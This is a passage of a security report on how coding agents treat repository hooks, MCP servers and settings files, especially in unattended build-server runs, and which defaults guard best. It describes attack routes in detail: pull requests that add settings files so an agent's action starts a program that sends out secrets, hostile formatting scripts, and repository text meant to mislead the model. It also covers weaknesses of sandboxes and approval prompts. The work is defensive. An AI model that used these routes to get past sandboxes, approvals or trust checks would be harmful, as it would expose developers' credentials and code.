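Calculating a digest is easy once a program has the list of files, but making the list is difficult because one file can refer to another in many ways. A script might build a file's name from several pieces, or a tool might load a configuration file by convention, even though no other file mentions it. Hossen began with 30 candidate sets, assembled by hand and by a program that followed references. The audit left 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and discarded 10, including 7 that Hossen could not complete.

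A coding agent could make the list, since its model has often read the repository already. In June 2026 Hossen tested this on four tasks, with Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three tasks depended on several files, and the fourth, a control, depended on one. In the part of the test where the agents could approve a set of files, Hossen counted 62 runs, after excluding two in which Codex had opened a folder containing an earlier reference list.

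The agents calculated the digest correctly in 61 of the 62 runs, but they chose files less consistently. In 59 runs the approval covered every file the audit had identified, which is good for safety, but only 24 of those matched the audit's list exactly. The other 35 included extra files, often because the agent had taken a whole folder. This may have been the better choice for one task, because the tool involved loads the folder itself. Counting those runs as exact raises the total to 40.

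The failures matter more than the average, as one deployment task shows. It used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud services from descriptions in text files. In 16 runs with the same files and prompt, the agents chose five different sets of files. Codex chose the audited files every time, but two of Claude Code's eight approvals included none of the 42 Terraform files, even though Claude Code mentioned in its written summaries for those runs that the workflow used Terraform. The digests were correct for the files chosen, so a program that checked only the digest would have accepted any later change to what the deployment created.

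Asking the agents whether one file was enough didn't help either. They answered no in 44 of 48 runs on the tasks with several files, but also in 15 of 16 control runs.

Codex ran with its reasoning effort set to none, and newer models would probably leave out fewer files. But nothing in a short list shows whether it is complete, so the agent program would still need another way to check it. In a hostile repository, the files the model reads to make the list could also contain text meant to mislead it.

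Hossen concludes that the program enforcing the approval should calculate the digest itself and treat the model's list of files as a proposal to check against a more reliable source. Some tools can list the files they used. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that includes the configuration used to create it. A project can also keep its own list of files, and the approval can cover both the list and the files. This works for a team guarding against later changes, but an author who planned an attack from the start could leave a file off the list.

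The simplest method is to tie the approval to whole folders and accept some unnecessary prompts. However, in two of the three tasks with several files, one relevant file lay outside the folders that held the rest. The same would be true of the formatting hook if its script were in a tools folder and its rules were in the project's main folder. An agent could deal with this by copying only the approved files into a separate folder and running the hook there, with access to nothing else in the repository except the file to be formatted. If the list of approved files left out the rules, the formatter would stop with an error or use its default style, and the developer would have a reason to correct the list.

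## What protects a run that nobody is watching?

Even if an agent ties an approval to an exact set of files, somebody has to approve again when those files change. Many projects now run coding agents on build servers, where nobody is present to do that. They often use GitHub Actions, an automation service that starts a job when, for example, somebody opens a pull request or comments on an issue. If the repository declares a hook, the agent program can't usefully ask for approval, because the job would wait for an answer until it ran out of time. It can only run the hook, refuse it, or follow a policy that somebody set beforehand.

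### Run, refuse or follow a policy

Claude Code's `-p` option is meant for scripts and automated jobs. According to Anthropic, a session started with it runs the hooks in a project's settings and connects to the servers in the project's `.mcp.json`, even if the user has never trusted the folder. Neither the trust prompt nor the separate prompt for MCP servers appears, so a stranger's repository goes through fewer checks on a build server than in an interactive session on a laptop.

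With the `--bare` option, Claude Code skips the project's hooks and servers but still loads skills from any extra folder named in the command. If that folder holds a stranger's pull request, Claude Code loads the stranger's skills.

Gemini CLI used to trust the folder automatically in unattended runs. Google changed this in version 0.39.1, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which rates the old behaviour 10 out of 10 for severity. Gemini CLI now ignores a project's settings in these runs until somebody marks the folder as trusted. This broke existing jobs that relied on those settings, and Google told their owners to review each one. Owners whose jobs handle only trusted input can set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. Everyone else should protect the job against malicious content before setting the same variable, though the variable doesn't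 indicate whether they have done so.

Codex lets users set a policy before the run. For build servers, OpenAI lists a read-only sandbox combined with an approval setting of "never", so Codex can read files but never stops to ask for more access. That suits code review. Fixing a bug requires wider permissions, and somebody has to choose them before knowing what the agent will try to do.

### TrustFall on a build server

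Adversa AI's TrustFall report of May 2026 also covered `claude-code-action`, Anthropic's official component for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions. The action starts Claude Code without a terminal, so the trust prompt cannot appear. It also switched on every MCP server the project declared. A pull request that added one settings file could therefore start a program on the build server. In a test on Adversa AI's own repository, the program sent out the job's environment variables within seconds, including a secret the researchers had planted.

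Anthropic had already fixed a flaw matching this description. According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026), the company reported the flaw on 12 February and received an automated reply the next day classifying it as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened the report the same day and confirmed a fix on 24 March, six weeks before TrustFall came out. Adversa AI names the version of Claude Code it tested but not the version of the action, so it's unclear whether the action was out of date or the fix doesn't cover this case.

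The fix takes the settings from the pull request's base branch, the branch it would be merged into, whose contents somebody with access to the project has already accepted. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored `.claude/` and `.mcp.json` from that branch before Claude Code starts, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. (Tenable gives the fixed version as 1.0.78.) The action deletes the pull request's copies first, and a settings file that the base branch lacks stays deleted.

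Replacing the whole folder avoids the need for a list of dangerous settings, but it interferes with some legitimate work. If a pull request improves a hook, the agent can't test the new version in this run, and if it commits every changed file at the end, it may accidentally undo the improvement.

It also covers only part of what a hook reads. Suppose the web project's settings file is in `.claude` and its formatting script is in the `tools` folder. The action restores the settings but not the script, so the approved hook would run the pull request's version of the script. *Security*, the action's guide, describes a workflow that avoids this by putting the base branch in the main folder and the pull request's files in a subfolder. Claude can read the files in the subfolder, but the project's hooks don't run scripts from there.

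The guide recommends that layout for workflows started by `pull_request_target`, a trigger that gives the job the project's secrets even when the pull request comes from a stranger. Adversa AI more bluntly advises running the agent only on branches where somebody has already reviewed the commits. That would rule out most automatic code review, which is useful because it happens before a person has looked at the code.

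Anthropic told Mindgard that when developers trust a folder on their own machine, that trust also covers later changes to it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes a reply that the trust extends to other branches too, and that a malicious pull request is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". A maintainer who opens a stranger's branch locally may therefore have less protection than the build server does.

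### Who can start a run

The action makes two checks before Claude starts, according to Anthropic's current documentation. On issue and pull request events, the person who triggered the run must have write access to the repository. On every event, the action rejects bots unless the workflow lists them. Scheduled runs skip the first check because no user wrote anything to trigger them.

A project can loosen both checks, sometimes by more than it intends. The action doesn't check whether an allowed bot has access to the repository. *Security* warns that if a public project allows all bots, anyone's app may be able to start a run with its own prompt. Another option lets named users, or everyone, start runs without write access. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a researcher's finding that misconfiguring this option could let attackers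 steal GitHub tokens and use one workflow to gain more privileges in another.

Even strict checks verify only who started the run, not who wrote the files. In the flaw Tenable reported, a maintainer could trigger the attack by asking Claude to look at a stranger's pull request. The maintainer has write access and so passes the check.

When a pull request from a fork (a stranger's copy of the repository) triggers a run on a public repository, GitHub withholds secrets from that run, so Anthropic's example review workflow handles only branches within the project. A project can also require a maintainer to approve an outside contributor's workflow before it starts, though this does little if the maintainer doesn't read the settings files. Adversa AI suggests an automatic check that fails whenever a pull request adds or changes `.mcp.json`, so that somebody reviews the file before the agent runs.

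### How projects configure these runs

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) measured how many projects use safeguards like these. The researchers started with 196,938 GitHub repositories that had at least 300 commits and recent activity, whether or not they used an agent. They then searched the workflow files for signs of an agent, such as a vendor's action or a shell command that starts one. In early October 2026, 4,598 of the repositories had a total of 9,265 such workflows. The researchers inferred that 38 percent of the workflows review code, 34 percent sort incoming issues, and only 6 percent write new code.

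| Workflows | Safeguard in the workflow file | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by issues or comments | Limits who can start the run | 85% |
| Triggered by issues or comments | Declares the permissions of the job's GitHub token | 19% |
| Triggered by `pull_request_target` (327 workflows) | Limits who can start the run | 55% |
| Written for GitHub Agentic Workflows (1,120 files) | Sets its own network policy | 50.8% |
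| Written for GitHub Agentic Workflows (1,120 files) | Declares a sandbox | 2.7% |

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system that turns written instructions into a workflow.

Projects that let issues and comments start an agent usually control who can start it, but much less often state what the job may do afterwards. This leaves them poorly protected against an attack like Tenable's, where a trusted person starts the run and only the token's limits would contain the damage. The 327 `pull_request_target` workflows are more worrying because nearly half declare no limit on who can start them, and the trigger can expose the project's secrets.

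These figures describe what the files declare, which can differ from what happens in a run. A workflow that declares no token permissions gets the repository's default, which may already be narrow. Some workflows with no declared limit on users call Anthropic's action, which runs its own check. The 2.7 percent includes only workflows with explicit sandbox settings, so others may also have run in a sandbox. Ogenrwot and colleagues describe their flags for user limits as a basis for exploration, not a security assessment.

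The researchers' method of finding agents is fairly reliable. Two of them checked a sample of matches by hand and confirmed 96 percent of those on vendors' actions and 82 percent of those on shell commands. In some of the false matches, an agent was only installed or mentioned by name.

Among workflows that newly adopted an agent, the share that started it through a vendor's ready-made action fell from 73.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while the share using direct shell commands rose from 7.3 to 27.6 percent. A workflow that calls `claude -p` itself gets neither the action's check on users nor the restored settings. According to *Security*, `claude-code-base-action`, a simpler component that Anthropic also publishes, also lacks both protections. Dedicated actions still account for 77 percent of the workflows that use Claude.

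Workflows that issues or comments trigger pin 24 percent of their dedicated actions to an exact commit. Adversa AI recommends pinning because someone who takes over an action's repository then can't change what the workflow runs. But the March fix reached projects automatically only if they followed a moving label such as `v1`. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) advises everyone who had pinned the action to a vulnerable version to update it themselves. Pinning is still reasonable for a project that also has a routine for picking up security fixes.

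### Limiting what the job can reach

A hostile script on a build server is most dangerous when the job holds valuable credentials. *Security* says that Anthropic's GitHub app gets a short-lived token that works only in the repository where the run started. The guide tells projects that let people without write access start runs not to use a personal access token instead. That token stays the same between runs, so an attacker who manipulates the model could recover it piece by piece.

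A project can also use workload identity federation to avoid storing a long-lived Claude key that an attacker could steal. GitHub issues the job a signed token that identifies it, and Anthropic exchanges the token for access to the model. However, eSecurity Planet reports that these GitHub identity tokens were among the most valuable targets in attacks on the action, because an attacker could use them to obtain more privileged tokens.

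Giving a credential a short lifetime mainly prevents later misuse, because a script that runs during the job can use the credential before it expires. Narrow permissions also limit what the script can do during the run. For example, a job that reviews code needs to read the project and post comments, but it doesn't need the key that publishes the project's packages.

Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credential off the machine in its own cloud sessions. According to Anthropic, a proxy adds the credential to requests after they leave the machine and blocks requests to delete branches or push tags. A hostile script in the session couldn't copy the credential, but it might still push a bad commit to a branch the session is allowed to update.

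An administrator can also set the agent's policy before the run through managed settings, which can block a project's MCP servers and make Claude Code's sandbox compulsory. Anthropic says that when the sandbox is compulsory, Claude Code has, since version 2.1.285, ignored repository settings that would loosen it, such as a list of commands to run outside the sandbox. But the policy file has to be on the machine before the agent starts, and a new build machine won't have one unless somebody puts it there.

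Deleting the machine after each job removes any program a script left behind and any credentials saved on the disk. It also keeps one project's job from reading another's files. But it can't take back anything the script sent out during the job. A build machine that the project reuses lacks these protections.

### Which helper scripts a sandbox covers

An agent described as "sandboxed" may have only some of its processes inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which is off by default, covers the shell commands that the model generates. Hooks, local MCP servers and credential helpers run outside it with the user's full access. To cover them too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which applies similar limits to any process.

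| Arrangement | Model's shell commands | Hooks | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its built-in sandbox on | Inside, with some exceptions | Outside | Outside |
| Claude Code entirely within a container, virtual machine or sandbox runtime | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Codex with its built-in sandbox | Inside | Unclear | Unclear |

Codex has its sandbox on by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes limits that block network access and let Codex write only in the active workspace. It is less clear whether those limits apply to the hooks and MCP servers that Codex starts itself, because in the GitSpawn flaw a program that Codex started through Git ran outside the sandbox. OpenClaw handles a similar problem cautiously, according to its documentation. When it uses Codex with OpenClaw's own sandbox on, the Codex process stays outside that sandbox, so OpenClaw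 turns off the user's MCP servers instead of letting them run outside it too.

Anthropic considers Claude Code's built-in sandbox insufficient alone for fully unattended runs. It advises people who turn off permission prompts to always run the whole program inside an outer boundary. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to check actions, doesn't strictly require this boundary. Anthropic still recommends it as a second layer, because the classifier evaluates actions one at a time and doesn't limit what an approved action can reach.

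By default, if the built-in sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it. A developer at a terminal might notice, but a job on a build server would carry on. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code stop instead. Sandboxed commands can also read most of the computer by default, including files that hold credentials, unless somebody lists those files as off limits.

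Network limits make it less dangerous for a script to read a key, since the script still has to send the key somewhere. But most build jobs need to reach GitHub, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` may give a script a way to send data out.

### Isolation instead of approval

Isolation has an advantage over approval because nobody has to judge the script, so a tired reviewer can't weaken the protection by clicking "yes". This makes it suitable for test hooks, which file digests can't practically cover. It also covers commands that the model chooses itself, such as the setup step in the 0DIN demonstration, and startup actions that no one has yet recognised as a risk.

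Isolation protects the host machine and whatever else is on it, but much of what an attacker wants may be inside the isolated environment. The agent needs the project's source code to do its work, and if it has to change that code, a hostile hook running beside it can change it too. Suppose a build job formats the web project, packages it and publishes the result from a disposable virtual machine. A hostile formatter could add a line to the login page, and the job would publish the altered page for every visitor, even though the isolation worked as designed and GitHub deleted the machine on schedule.

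Files written inside a sandbox may also be used later by a program outside it.

In this example, it would help to split the work into two jobs. The agent could work in one that has no publishing key, and the other could publish the result after a person had accepted the change. Anthropic's action already works partly this way. By default, when somebody asks Claude in a comment for a change, it commits the work to a new branch and supplies a link, and a person has to open the pull request. The reviewer then approves the finished code instead of the script, and may well spot a strange line in the login page. But the code wouldn't show the reviewer that the script had also copied a credential and sent it elsewhere.

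## Should an agent run, ask about or refuse repository scripts by default?

Isolation limits what a hostile script can do after it starts, but an agent still has to decide whether to start it. The default matters because, as Adversa AI observes, developers usually install an agent, accept its defaults and don't read the settings reference. The main candidates are these:

| Default | What happens to the web project's formatting hook | Closest current example |
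|---|---|---|
| Run after folder trust | Runs whenever its event occurs | Hooks in Claude Code |
| Ask about each script | Runs if the user accepts a prompt that names it | Claude Code's prompt for MCP servers |
| Ask again on change | Runs until it changes, then needs a new "yes" | Cursor's MCP approvals |
| Run only in a sandbox | Runs without a prompt but can reach little beyond the project | opam's build commands |
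| Refuse unless allowed from outside the repository | Stays off until the user or an administrator adds it to a list that the repository can't change | Claude Code when it accepts only managed hooks |

The user can end up running a script whether the agent asks about it or refuses it by default. The difference matters when the user gives the decision little thought. A prompt interrupts someone who wants to get on with their work, and pressing Enter may accept it. An agent that refuses carries on without the script, and the user enables it only if they find they want it. Codex's hook review falls between the two. It shows new hooks at startup but skips them until the user has reviewed them.

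A developer can already get the strictest default in Claude Code by putting a managed settings file on their own machine, as Adversa AI recommends for blocking project MCP servers. According to Anthropic, the equivalent setting for hooks turns off those in the developer's personal settings as well as the repository's.

### The argument for refusing

The case for default-deny has four premises:

1. Most projects work without repository scripts.
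2. Users can't tell at a glance whether a script is safe.
3. A hostile script can do a lot of harm.
4. Turning on a wanted script costs little.

Npm offers good evidence that few projects need such scripts, since only 2.2 percent of its packages had install scripts in 2021. Kapner and colleagues found hook or settings files in 20 percent of a sample that already favoured agent tooling. Skipping a hook also tends to break less than skipping an install script. The canvas package doesn't work without its install script, but the model's edit still works without the formatting hook, though some of the spacing is wrong. MCP servers and credential helpers are harder to do without, because an agent that can't sign in to a cloud service can't finish a task that uses it.

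There is also good evidence that users can't judge scripts at a glance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A prompt for the formatting hook would have the same weakness, and npm's approval tool already does.

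Someone who can't judge a script at a prompt won't judge it any better when adding it to an allowlist, so refusing scripts by default mainly protects people who never enable the script because they don't need it. The growth in pnpm's downloads suggests that developers will put up with this default, but it doesn't show whether they read what they approve.

The harm from a hostile script can certainly be large, as the npm worms showed. How often a user meets one is a separate matter, and a rough calculation helps to connect the two. Refusing is worth the trouble when

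```
p × s × H  >  u × c
```

where p is the chance that a newly opened project has a hostile script, s is the share of hostile scripts that users would leave off, H is the cost of a compromise, u is the share of projects with a script the user wants, and c is the cost of enabling it. Suppose that enabling a script takes two minutes, one project in five has a wanted script, cleaning up after an attack takes 80 hours, and users leave half of the hostile scripts off. Refusing then pays if more than one new project in 6,000 is hostile. These numbers are only illustrative. A stolen publishing key could cost far more than 80 hours, which would lower the threshold. But if users enable every script they meet, s is zero and refusing achieves nothing.

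Opting in would take more work with a coding agent than it does with a package manager. A team shares npm's allowlist through `package.json`, so one person can approve a script for everyone. If an agent accepted a list from the repository, a stranger could approve their own hooks. Each member of a 30-person team would therefore have to enable the formatting hook separately, unless an administrator did it for everyone. That is little work for one developer, but a nuisance for a team with no administrator.

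### The argument for running after trust

The best argument against refusing scripts by default is that most users will soon install the project's packages and run its tests anyway, so blocking a hook protects them very little.

This reply doesn't cover people who only read the project, and it fails when a user has limited the model's commands. In Claude Code, the auto-mode classifier can block a dangerous test command and the built-in sandbox can contain it, but neither applies to hooks. The more a user restricts the model's commands, the more protection an unrestricted hook bypasses.

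Teams also have good reason to share settings through the repository, and sometimes they have few alternatives. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code session in the cloud starts from a fresh copy of the repository. It reads the project's shared settings file and any policy the organisation delivers online, but not the settings on the user's own machine. If users had to approve hooks in their personal settings, those approvals wouldn't reach the cloud session. This is a strong argument for shared settings, but not every kind has to take effect without approval. A team can share a default model or a list of forbidden commands without starting a program on anybody's machine.

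The remaining argument is that people approve frequent prompts without reading them. This is a strong argument against asking often, but it doesn't apply to refusing, which needs no prompt.

### How people answer prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they don't accept everything it proposes. In June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point used the mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

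An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers is a better test of attention. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

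Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code or credentials of their own at stake, so they may well have been less careful than they would be at work. Even if developers rejected three times as many of the dangerous commands on their own machines, they would still approve more than half.

Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The seven kinds included destructive commands and changes to production settings. The rate was similar among people who reviewed the agent's code carefully (61 percent) and the rest (67 percent), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

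Developers who knew about the risks didn't review more carefully either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the survey gives little reason to expect that more warnings would make people read prompts.

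Developers who inspected the changed lines in the agent's code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without careful review. This is only a correlation, but it lends some support to showing users what has changed in a script instead of asking them to approve the whole script again.

An agent also shouldn't take repeated approvals as a sign that the user trusts it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that such approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

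When Anthropic closed Mindgard's report, it pointed to code review as the way to catch hostile changes, but habit may make reviewers less careful too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The agents' code may have improved, but if the reviewers also became less careful, a hostile settings change would be more likely to get through.

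Asking about each script looks like weak protection unless the prompt preselects "no". A prompt about a hook would be rare and would usually appear at the start of a session, when Anthropic's testers did best, but roughly five in six of them accepted the dangerous command even then.

Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. In a simulation with an assumed level of user fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a policy that asked only about payment amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31 percent of sessions, and 25 of those percentage points came from actions the policy no longer asked about. This suggests that an agent should stop asking about harmless commands but still ask about things like a new hook.

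### Protective hooks

An agent that refuses every repository hook also refuses the ones that restrain it, such as the hook that keeps the model from editing `.env`. A deny rule can impose the same restriction without running any of the repository's code. It is a line in the settings file that names a tool and a path, and the agent program enforces it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies a project's deny rules even before the user trusts the folder. A rule against editing `.env` also covers some shell commands that the hook misses.

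Other checks need code because a deny rule can't express them. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that keeps the model working until the project's tests pass. The agent program can't reliably tell such a hook from a hostile one, which could respond to the same event, return a sensible answer and steal a key in the meantime. A hook that answers "allow" can also skip a permission prompt, although the user's deny rules still apply.

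An agent could keep some of these checks by running the script in a sandbox with no network access and acting on the result only when the check fails. This would work for a script that compares file names. A hook that runs the tests would need more access, so the user would still have to decide whether to allow that access.

An agent that refuses to run a hook can either skip it and continue, as npm 12 does with install scripts, or stop, as pnpm does. Skipping suits the formatter, because the worst result is untidy code. It suits a guard much less, because the agent would keep working with less protection than the team intended. Similarly, when a Claude Code hook fails, most actions go ahead by default, but the hook's author can specify that a failure should block the action.

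The event that triggers a hook can help the agent decide what to do. A hook that runs after an edit can't undo it, so the agent can skip the hook and display a notice. If the agent skips a hook that runs before edits, it could ask the user to approve each edit the hook would have checked, or refuse those edits on a build server, where nobody can answer. Both are better than stopping all work, which would let a hostile repository author present malware as a safety check and force the user to enable it before the agent would do anything.

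### Narrowing without widening

Deny rules follow the broader principle that a repository may narrow what an agent can do but not widen it. This is easy to apply when a setting's values run from loose to strict, because the agent can use the stricter of the user's value and the project's. For instance, Claude Code has a setting to accept, hold or refuse messages from other sessions. Anthropic lets a project make this setting stricter but ignores any attempt by the project to loosen it.

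Claude Code follows a weaker version for permission rules. It applies a project's deny rules at once and its allow rules only after the user trusts the folder, so a repository can still widen the agent's permissions once the user does. Adversa AI recommends a stricter version, in which Claude Code would ignore allow rules in project files. Developers who wanted the agent to run the tests without asking would then each have to add that rule themselves.

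A setting that sounds restrictive can weaken the user's protection. A repository could use Claude Code's setting for disabling all hooks to switch off a guard that the user had set up for every project, because the project's value overrides the user's. Anthropic sensibly doesn't let a project file turn on the export of session records, but the file can turn export off even if the user's own settings turned it on. That protects privacy and could also remove evidence of an attack. In both cases, an administrator's settings override the project's. A safer test for whether a project should be able to change a setting is whether the change could leave the user with less protection.

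Hooks fail this test even when they are meant to protect the user, because they let the repository's author start processes on the user's machine.

### Different defaults for different settings

No single default suits everything in a project's settings file. The arguments so far support something like this:

| What the setting does | Example | Best-supported default |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects credentials | The address that receives the agent's model requests | Ignore it in project files |
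| Approves itself | A project's approval of its own MCP servers | Ignore it in project files |
| Starts a process, or changes which program starts | A hook, a local MCP server or a search path | Refuse until the user allows it, and ask again on change |
| Restricts actions | A deny rule | Apply it immediately |

Few users need a repository to decide where their credentials go. A company that routes model requests through its own server can set that server's address for its staff. Anthropic already ignores project settings that would change the user's sign-in token, and there seems to be little reason to be more lenient with other credential settings. An agent also shouldn't rely on a repository's approval of its own scripts, because that approval shows only what the repository's author wants.

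Choosing a default is hardest for settings that start a process, because teams have legitimate uses for them and a mistake can do serious damage. Refusing to run them until the user opts in fits the evidence better than asking at startup, since most people say yes to prompts. Asking again when a setting changes protects users who have opted in, though they may also approve some of those prompts without reading them.

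Running every script in a sandbox would avoid much of this choice. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. A sandbox-only default would work well from the start for formatters, which need only the project's files, but poorly for helpers. A server that queries a test database needs a network connection, and a credential helper has to fetch credentials, which a sandbox should keep away from untrusted code.

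### Three people open the web project

Three people might open the web project with its formatting hook. The maintainer wrote the hook. A new contributor found the project on GitHub and wants to fix a bug. A job candidate received a copy from a supposed recruiter, and the formatting script in that copy is malicious.

| Default | Maintainer | New contributor | Job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run after trust | Formatting works at once | Formatting works at once | The script runs with full access |
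| Ask about each script | Answers one easy question | Answers one question with little to go on | Probably says yes |
| Ask again on change | Also answers questions about the team's own edits | Has a chance to catch later tampering | Gets no extra help, because the first version is hostile |
| Run only in a sandbox | Formatting works | Formatting works | The script can alter the exercise but can't reach keys elsewhere |
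| Refuse unless allowed from outside | Enables the hook once | Gets untidy edits until they enable it | The script stays off unless they enable it |

The maintainer loses a minute or two under the stricter defaults and gains little at first, since they already know what the script does. They benefit later if someone steals a colleague's account and changes the script, provided the agent asks again before running it.

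The contributor knows less, and a quick look at the script may not tell them much. But they can work without the script. If their edits have the wrong spacing, the project's automated checks or a reviewer will probably catch it, and the contributor can run the formatter then. The model might also offer to run the formatter as an ordinary shell command, which would restore the permission checks that the hook avoids.

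The candidate has the most to lose and is the least likely to refuse a prompt. If the agent refuses scripts by default, the candidate can open the project and ask the agent about the code without starting the hostile hook. The recruiter could still tell them to enable the hook, but that request would be unusual, whereas accepting a trust prompt is routine.

To read the project first, the candidate can run Claude Code with `--setting-sources user`, which makes it ignore the project's settings files and MCP servers. Anthropic suggests this option for unattended runs in a repository that somebody else wrote. It discards the project's deny rules along with its hooks, but losing those rules doesn't matter when the author is hostile. The protection lasts only until the candidate installs the packages or runs the tests, so the coding still needs a disposable environment.
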